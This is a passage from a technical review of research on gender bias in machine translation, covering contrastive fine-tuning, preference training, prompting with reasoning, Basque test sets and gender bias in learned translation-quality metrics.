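In an example with invented numbers, a sentence about a woman has a similarity of 0.6 to both another sentence about a woman and one about a man. The fraction is then ½ and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02 with τ at 0.1. The two sentences about women may have nothing in common except gender, so the encoder can lower the loss across many batches only by making gender more prominent in its vectors.

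Training on this loss alone would damage the model. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise a combination of three losses:

L = (1 − α) × L_MT + α × L_KD + λ × L_GC

L_MT is the ordinary translation loss. L_KD, the knowledge distillation loss, penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a frozen copy of the original, whereas Elastic Weight Consolidation restricts changes to the parameters. Lee and colleagues set α to 0.4 and λ to 1.

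Most of the gain comes from the L_GC part of the loss. Averaged over ten languages, WinoMT accuracy rose from 46.2% to 52.0% with the translation loss alone, to 63.5% with L_GC alone, and to 67.4% with all three parts. With L_GC alone, the model performed best within the first 200 steps, after which both its translations and its gender accuracy quickly got worse.

To see how fine-tuning had changed the encoder, Lee and colleagues put 40 occupations into "He is [occupation]" and "She is [occupation]". The average distance between an occupation's vectors in the two sentences grew from 0.19 to 0.59. A clustering algorithm that wasn't given the pronouns sorted the vectors into two groups, which closely matched the pronouns after fine-tuning but not before. The fine-tuned encoder's vector for a noun clearly depends on the pronoun, but each sentence mentions only one person, so the test can't show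 whether the encoder connects a pronoun to the right noun.

The method does little to make the encoder link "she" only to the noun it refers to, since the encoder can lower the loss by associating "she" with every noun. That fits the method's large effect on the second person in WinoMT's sentences. MT-GenEval can't detect this problem, because its counterfactual passages never mention people of different genders. Lee and colleagues even selected their training sentences with the same list of gendered words that Currey and colleagues had used to find candidate sentences for MT-GenEval.

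### Learning gender from Turkish

Turkish has no grammatical gender, and its pronoun *o* means "he", "she" or "it". Lee and colleagues used contrastive learning to fine-tune SMaLL-100 to translate from English into Turkish and, for comparison, into German. They took both datasets from TED talks.

The model fine-tuned on Turkish improved in all ten WinoMT languages. The model fine-tuned on German was only 3.6 points more accurate on average. Turkish translations contain almost no feminine or masculine forms, so the improvement must have come mainly from the English side, through the encoder.

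Contrastive learning carried over so well to other languages because SMaLL-100 uses the same encoder for every target language. When the encoder distinguishes "he" from "she" more clearly, the decoder can use that distinction in all of them. Researchers could therefore also use the method for a target language that has no morphological analyser or handcrafted translations, provided the model has already learned the feminine forms.

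### Translation quality and stereotypes

Building better translation models also raises gender accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared seven models from the SMaLL-100, M2M-100 and NLLB-200 families. Average spBLEU correlated strongly with accuracy on WinoMT (0.98) and negatively with ΔR, the recall gap between men and women (−0.96). But the stereotype gap, ΔS, also rose with spBLEU (0.91).

Kocmi and colleagues had found the same pattern among the WMT systems of 2020, but with weaker correlations. Lee and colleagues' higher correlations come from only seven closely related models and from averages over ten languages, which smooth out much of the variation. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they tested didn't fit the pattern. Its spBLEU of 27.0 was below that of all three families, but its accuracy of 54.3% was higher than M2M-100's.

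Part of the rise in ΔS may again reflect the weaker models' masculine default. But NLLB-200 still had a ΔS of 24.5 and an accuracy of 61.7%, so better general translation had not removed its stereotypes.

Contrastive learning both raised accuracy and lowered ΔS, including in larger models. The figures are averages over all the languages in each test, before and after fine-tuning on German.

| Model | WinoMT accuracy | ΔR | ΔS | MT-GenEval, explicit accuracy | spBLEU |
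|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL-100 | 46.2 → 67.4 | 57.5 → 18.4 | 9.9 → 6.4 | 43.8 → 57.6 | 33.0 → 33.0 |
| M2M-100 (1.2 billion parameters) | 49.7 → 71.4 | 53.9 → 15.5 | 18.2 → 7.3 | 44.9 → 59.3 | 35.5 → 34.9 |
| NLLB-200 (1.3 billion parameters) | 61.7 → 78.2 | 29.3 → 6.2 | 24.5 → 6.1 | 57.1 → 69.9 | 40.5 → 40.0 |

NLLB-200 started with the largest stereotype gap and ended with the smallest. But this isn't strong evidence of better coreference, because in Spanish, French and Italian the same method made NLLB-200 much more likely to give both people the pronoun's gender.

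General translation quality fell only slightly, even in directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. For translation among 20 languages, many with little training data, SMaLL-100's average spBLEU fell from 16.1 to 15.8 with knowledge distillation and to 15.2 without it.

### A woman and a man in every sentence

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) tested transfer in the opposite direction, from languages without gendered pronouns into English. Its sentences always mention a woman and a man, so a model can't succeed by giving everyone the same gender. One Indonesian sentence describes an uncle who is an astronaut and an aunt who is a chef, then adds that *dia* ("he" or "she") often prepares food in zero gravity. Google Translate and GPT-4 translated *dia* as "she", while the paper's fine-tuned model correctly used "he".

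The researchers fine-tuned mBART-50 on Turkish, Persian and Indonesian sentences that gave every person a first name. GPT-4 wrote the English versions, and people checked them. The test set also included sentences written by people, sentences with titles or family roles instead of names ("the duke", "my aunt"), and two languages not in the training data, Estonian and Azerbaijani. The table shows how often the model chose the right pronoun when the context determined it, before and after fine-tuning.

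| Into English from | Sentences written by people | Titles and roles |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | 50% → 90% | 47% → 80% |
| Turkish | 25% → 90% | 36% → 70% |
| Indonesian | 55% → 91% | 51% → 74% |
| Estonian (not in training) | 41% → 87% | 42% → 76% |
| Azerbaijani (not in training) | 49% → 80% | 44% → 65% |

Guessing between "he" and "she" would give 50%, so the fine-tuned model learned to pick the right person, including in the new languages, but only for a narrow kind of sentence. Most examples introduce two people, each with a job or hobby, and then mention an activity that fits one of them. The sentences written by people seem to follow the same pattern, since the model did better on them than on titles and roles. Translating into English also requires only the right pronoun, since nouns and adjectives don't have to agree in gender.

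When the context didn't settle the gender, Zahraei and Emami counted a translation as correct only if it used "one", as in "One runs faster". The fine-tuned model learned this convention and reached 87.6% on the whole test, against 35.4% for GPT-4. On the sentences where the context settled the gender, GPT-4 was more accurate in every language.

The fine-tuned model also got worse at general translation. BLEU fell from about 15 to 13 on a mixed collection of texts, and COMET, a learned quality score, fell in all six languages tested. The training data contained no ordinary sentences. Including them had protected other models against this kind of loss.

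### When the instruction changes

Currey and colleagues suggested fine-tuning on MT-GenEval's development sentences as a more natural alternative to the handcrafted set. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) used 800 of these sentences so that a language model would keep following instructions about gender after being fine-tuned on a million translation examples. Their test instructed the model to use the opposite gender from the one in the English sentence. This measures how well the model follows instructions rather than how well it resolves coreference, but it does show how far such training transfers.

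The original model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, produced the requested gender in 51.5% of the Spanish translations. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 17.8%. Mixing in the gender examples raised it to 77.9%, but only when the test instruction was worded the same way as in training. When Scholz and colleagues trained the model with an instruction that had the same meaning but different wording, it scored 17.5%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning. In German, the scores were 83.5% with the same wording and 7.0% with different wording.

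Elastic Weight Consolidation didn't help with gender control either. It limited the loss on general benchmarks to 1.7 points, compared with 11.0 for ordinary fine-tuning, but left gender control in Spanish at 18.2%. Scholz and colleagues suggest that training on translations keeps changing the parameters the model needs to follow instructions about a translation, and that the method's penalty is too weak to prevent this.

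## Large language models as translators

General-purpose language models now do much of the translation that specialised systems used to do, and they still make gender coreference errors. On WinoMT, general models such as Llama 2 do worse than older translation systems such as NLLB-200 and mBART. Further training on translation tasks helps language models match the gender of the pronoun, and in Italian the best of these models now do so more often than the older systems. But this training doesn't reliably reduce their tendency to default to masculine forms. No published experiment seems to have compared the fine-tuning methods of 2020 to 2023 on a current language model, so it is unclear whether they would help more.

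### The gender a model assumes by default

Most of the models in the earlier experiments have an encoder and a decoder, but large language models usually have only a decoder. They process the instruction, the English sentence and the translation as one text, which they extend token by token.

In March 2026, Manna and colleagues tested three decoder-only models, each with 7 billion parameters, on translation from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on ordinary text and on translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means fine-tuning on translation tasks phrased as instructions.

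A model can get a woman's gender wrong because it ignores "she" or because it assumes that people in her job are men. Manna and colleagues measured the two separately. For the use of context, they counted the pairs of "he" and "she" sentences in which the model got both right. For the assumption, which they call Prior Bias, they used their "they" version of WinoMT:

masculine Prior Bias = masculine nouns / (masculine nouns + feminine nouns)

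Prior Bias isn't an error rate, since the English leaves the gender open. The table compares the three models with three older encoder-decoder systems. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Men correct | Women correct | Pairs correct | Masculine Prior Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 47.4 | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6 | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |
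| OPUS-MT | 42.6 | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | – |
| mBART | 60.9 | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |

Llama 2 and TowerBase beat only OPUS-MT, and TowerInstruct is about level with the other two. TowerBase, which is Llama 2 trained on more translations, is no better with gender than Llama 2. Instruction tuning then more than doubled the share of women translated correctly but lowered the share of men by 5.5 points, so some of the gain came from using feminine nouns more often in general. But the number of correct pairs also tripled, and a model that ignores the pronoun gets no pairs right, so TowerInstruct also makes better use of "he" and "she".

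TowerInstruct got the gender right for 40.9% of women in stereotypically male jobs, compared with 9.9% for Llama 2. For men in stereotypically female jobs, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 58.4%, and the stereotype gap ΔS stayed at about 25 points. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the instruction tuning caused the difference.

### Following "she" despite a masculine default

TowerInstruct had a lower Prior Bias, but such training does not generally have this effect. In November 2026, Manna and colleagues extended the test to Spanish, French and German and added Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, and two translation models built on it. Each cell gives the share of correct pairs, then the masculine Prior Bias.

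| From English into | Gemma 2 | GemmaX2 | TowerPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 10.2 / 85.7 | 43.2 / 78.1 | 64.3 / 89.1 |
| Spanish | 20.4 / 87.4 | 72.2 / 73.4 | 87.0 / 92.8 |
| French | 10.4 / 83.7 | 55.8 / 73.0 | 70.5 / 90.6 |
| German | 23.9 / 86.1 | 68.1 / 69.1 | 79.9 / 89.4 |

In Italian, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus both got more pairs right than mBART, which was the best of the older systems at 38.5%. TowerPlus is the best at following the pronoun in every language, but it also has the strongest masculine default. That default causes coreference errors only when the pronoun doesn't override it. TowerPlus clearly didn't improve by using feminine nouns everywhere, as the debiased version of OPUS-MT did for mechanics. It could still be applying the pronoun's gender to both people in the sentence, which this measure doesn't detect.

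Manna and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that override the default. Attention heads are components that carry information from one word to another, and these models have between 672 and 1,024 of them. The experiment went as follows:

1. Manna and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to "he" or "she" while the model was writing the profession.
2. They switched off the highest-ranked heads one after another, up to 20.
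3. After each step, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and the feminine article, such as Italian *il* and *la*. The article comes before the noun, so the model commits itself to a gender there.

The test used only sentences in which the complete model preferred the right article. In Italian, switching off four attention heads made TowerInstruct change to the masculine article in 74.3% of the sentences with "she", but to the feminine article in only 9.5% of those with "he". With 12 heads off, the figures for GemmaX2 were 49.6% and 8.2%. TowerPlus was more robust, at 27.2% and 0.6% with seven heads off. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing.

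This is stronger evidence than the earlier attention measurements because it shows that the heads affect the choice of gender. The models need information from the pronoun to write a feminine form, but they write the masculine one largely without it. Manna and colleagues suggest reducing bias by adapting only the relevant heads, but they haven't tried it.

They also give an example dated July 26, 2026, in which ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine *la governante* whether "she" or "he" had helped clean the room. The example is not ideal, since *il governante* normally means a ruler, but it shows that a recent commercial system can still leave the noun unchanged when the pronoun changes.

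### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

Few researchers have fine-tuned a language model on gender-balanced translations. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-4 to correct training data, but the model they fine-tuned was a speech translation system. Zahraei and Emami fine-tuned mBART-50, an encoder-decoder model, on 1,810 sentences. Scholz and colleagues came closest. They added examples from MT-GenEval when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, but in their test they asked the model to reverse the gender in the English sentence.

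The added examples did not reduce general translation quality. COMET, a learned quality score, rose from 86.0 to 87.0 after fine-tuning with or without them. The model fine-tuned without them had lost most of its ability to follow gender instructions, so a developer who looked only at COMET would have missed the loss. The examples' benefit did not extend to control over formal and informal address, which fine-tuning had also damaged.

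Selective Projection Decay preserved some gender control without any gender examples. It pulls parameters back towards their original values only when an update seems harmful. With this method, the Spanish model followed 38.5% of the gender instructions, compared with 17.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but it followed far fewer than with the added examples.

A model can score low on this test without making more coreference errors. If Scholz and colleagues scored each sentence separately, a model that always used the masculine would satisfy about half the requests. The fine-tuned model's score of 17.8% would then suggest that it mostly kept the gender of the English sentence, as a translator should without the test's unusual instruction.

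Another possibility is to train on pairs of translations, one preferred and one rejected. For the sentence about the doctor who had been busy, the preferred German translation would begin with *Die Ärztin* and the rejected one with *Der Arzt*. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) uses the standard method, Direct Preference Optimization, to reduce gender bias in language models, though not in translation. For an English sentence x with a preferred translation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

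L = −log σ(β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

where

- p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original.
- σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how strongly the changes in probability count.

At the start, p equals p₀, so the difference in the brackets is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 1, if training doubles the probability of the preferred translation and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22.

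The preferred and rejected translations can differ only in gendered words, so the whole training signal concerns gender, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning most of the loss comes from other words. A rejected translation could also contain the opposite mistake, giving the pronoun's gender to the other person in the sentence when the sentence makes that person's gender clear too. The handcrafted set has no examples that penalise this mistake.

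*ConGA* proposes using its gender annotations to build such pairs, but there seem to be no published results for translation. The nearest precedent is Emelin and Sennrich's penalty for preferring a wrong pronoun, which helped in German and French but not in Russian.

### Worked examples and reasoning in the prompt

Prompting requires no training. In 2024, Sant and colleagues tested it on the chat version of Llama 2 for translation into Catalan and Spanish. Every prompt contained five sample translations. The table gives accuracy on WinoMT.

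| Samples in the prompt | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| General text | 46.4 | 53.3 |
| Sentences from MuST-SHE | 46.9 | 49.9 |
| The same kind of sentences, with an explanation of gender bias | 46.9 | 50.6 |
| Invented sentences in the style of WinoMT | 46.6 | 49.8 |
| Invented sentences with detailed reasoning | 55.2 | 60.6 |
| Invented sentences with short reasoning | 58.8 | 65.0 |

Examples alone didn't help, even though the invented examples included many women and many people in jobs that contradict gender stereotypes. Telling the model about gender bias didn't help either. Accuracy rose only when the examples also showed the steps for working out whom the pronoun refers to, and a brief outline of the steps worked better than a full explanation. The model evidently had some ability to resolve the pronoun but didn't use it when it translated directly.

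The best prompt raised accuracy by 12.4 points in Catalan and 11.7 in Spanish. ΔS fell from 33.1 to 27.8 in Catalan and from 32.0 to 22.1 in Spanish. BLEU dropped by 0.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the language and test set. The handcrafted set had raised Spanish accuracy by 21.0 points in the Microsoft model of Naik and colleagues, which started from a similar level (55.8%). The models differ too much for a fair comparison, but the prompt doesn't seem to be a full replacement for fine-tuning. It also slows every translation, because the model has to process the samples and write out its reasoning.

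Sant and colleagues chose the prompt that scored best on WinoMT, and the examples in it imitate WinoMT's sentences, so part of the gain may be specific to that test. The prompt also reduced bias on BUG and MuST-SHE, though less on MuST-SHE, where the gender cues are more varied.

*FairTranslate* (2025) tested four prompts for translation from English into French, some with moral arguments for inclusive language and some with linguistic guidance. The more informative prompts generally raised BLEU for gender-inclusive forms but lowered it for masculine and feminine ones, though the masculine versions still scored highest.

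### Translating from and into Basque

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns don't distinguish "he" from "she". In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) built two tests, one for translation from Basque and one for translation into it.

For the first test, they translated WinoMT into Basque with GPT-4o, corrected the result by hand and removed duplicates, since the "he" and "she" versions of a sentence become identical in Basque. This left 1,827 sentences. Fifteen systems translated them into Spanish, and all but one also translated them into French. As with Prior Bias, either gender is correct in the translation. The test therefore extends the finding of a masculine default from English to a source language with no gendered pronouns.

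All the systems favoured masculine nouns. Murillo and colleagues compared the output with employment statistics for the Basque Country, using a measure called GRAPE:

GRAPE = share of a gender in the translations / share of that gender in the occupation − 1

A score of 0 means that a system uses a gender as often as expected from employment figures, and a score of 1 means that it uses that gender twice as often. Women make up 96.5% of housekeepers, but the masculine score for housekeepers in Spanish was 23.4, meaning that the systems used the masculine about 24 times as often as expected. They also made receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers mostly masculine. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently made feminine.

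Murillo and colleagues also calculated how closely the gender of each occupation in the translations followed the employment figures. In Spanish, the correlation was 0.49 for GPT-5, 0.44 for NLLB-200, 0.26 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. Extra training on Basque raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.41 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

A high correlation isn't clearly good, however, because it means the model assigns gender partly by occupation, which causes errors when a pronoun contradicts the stereotype. NLLB-200 had the second-highest correlation here, and a smaller version had a ΔS of 33.9 on the Spanish WinoMT.

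These figures, published in March 2026, are among the newest on gender in translation for large commercial models. But the models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Murillo and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek with none. The main limitation is that the test contains no pronouns that indicate anyone's gender, so it doesn't measure how often these models make coreference errors. The November results for TowerPlus are more informative about those errors, though TowerPlus is a much smaller model.

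In the second test, which runs in the opposite direction, Murillo and colleagues took 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences about people, wrote a masculine and a feminine version of each, and had the systems translate both into Basque. Translation quality hardly differed between the two versions. The gap in chrF++, a score based on overlapping characters and words, was under 0.5 points for every system when translating from Spanish. Two systems did significantly better on the feminine versions when translating from English, NLLB-200 by 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 1.1.

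Currey and colleagues had earlier found that commercial systems scored 9.6 BLEU points higher on masculine sentences than on feminine ones when translating into languages with grammatical gender. In Basque, where a system can hardly produce a wrong gender form, the advantage for men almost disappears. This is consistent with wrong forms having caused much of the earlier gap, although the systems and scores also differ.

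### Quality scores that favour masculine forms

Developers increasingly rely on learned scorers that rate a translation without a human reference. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, tested 11 of them in eight languages. They gave each scorer human translations that differed only in gender. When the English left the gender open, most scorers rated the masculine version higher. When the English settled it, they sometimes preferred the wrong version, and usually more often for women:

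| Scorer | Error rate | Errors on women for each error on men |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 1.15 |

The imbalance grew when only the preceding sentence indicated the gender. When Zaranis and colleagues supplied that sentence and a machine translation of it, CometKiwi 22 made 6.7 times as many errors on women as on men. GPT-4o's error rate in this setting was 44%, largely because it gave both versions the same score in 38% of cases, which the researchers counted as errors.

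A biased scorer can affect a translation model at several stages, including data filtering. A developer who used CometKiwi 23 XXL to filter Italian training data, with a minimum score of 0.8, would keep 75% of the masculine translations but only 63% of the feminine ones. This scorer made the fewest errors when gender was unambiguous, so accuracy in those cases doesn't guarantee balanced filtering. Filtering could therefore unbalance a dataset that began with equal numbers of women and men, even before fine-tuning starts.

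Scorers can also choose among finished translations. Zaranis and colleagues had TowerInstruct produce 50 translations of each sentence and used CometKiwi 22 to select one. Quality rose by about 0.9 COMET points, while the surplus of masculine over feminine forms grew slightly, from 45.7 to 46.8 points. When CometKiwi 23 XXL made the selection instead, the surplus fell to 43.5. The effect on gender was small in both cases, but a developer couldn't have told its direction from the improved quality score alone.

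In 2026, Jang and colleagues found the same preference for masculine forms in newer metrics. When the source text did not specify gender, COMETKiwi 23 XL scored feminine French translations almost 10% lower than masculine ones, while MetricX 24 XL's scores for the two differed by no more than 0.2% in German and Hindi. A fine-tuned model that uses more feminine forms could therefore score lower than the original on some metrics even if its translations were equally good.

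This doesn't invalidate the quality checks in the fine-tuning and prompting experiments. Yehudai, Sant and Scholz and their colleagues used COMET, which compares the output with a human reference, whereas these bias tests examined metrics that don't use one. A reference in the right gender should reduce the problem. But COMET scores on general text, like BLEU scores, are still a poor measure of how well a system handles gender.

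Jang and colleagues' remedy, FairQE, corrects a scorer instead of replacing it. A language model finds the gender cues and writes versions of the translation in other genders. The ordinary scorer rates all of them, and a second prompt asks the language model for its own rating, q_LLM. The final score is

q = w × q_LLM + (1 − w) × q_scorer, with w = B / (1 + B)

where B measures how much the ordinary scores depend on gender when it is open, or favour the wrong gender when it is settled. Suppose the gender is open and the scorer gives the masculine version 0.80 and the feminine one 0.70. Jang and colleagues multiply this gap by 5, so B is 0.5 and the language model's rating counts for a third of the result.

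With COMETKiwi 22 as the scorer, FairQE scored the correctly gendered translation higher in 74.0% of Hindi cases, up from 55.3%. Its agreement with human quality ratings in German also improved, from 0.74 to 0.81.
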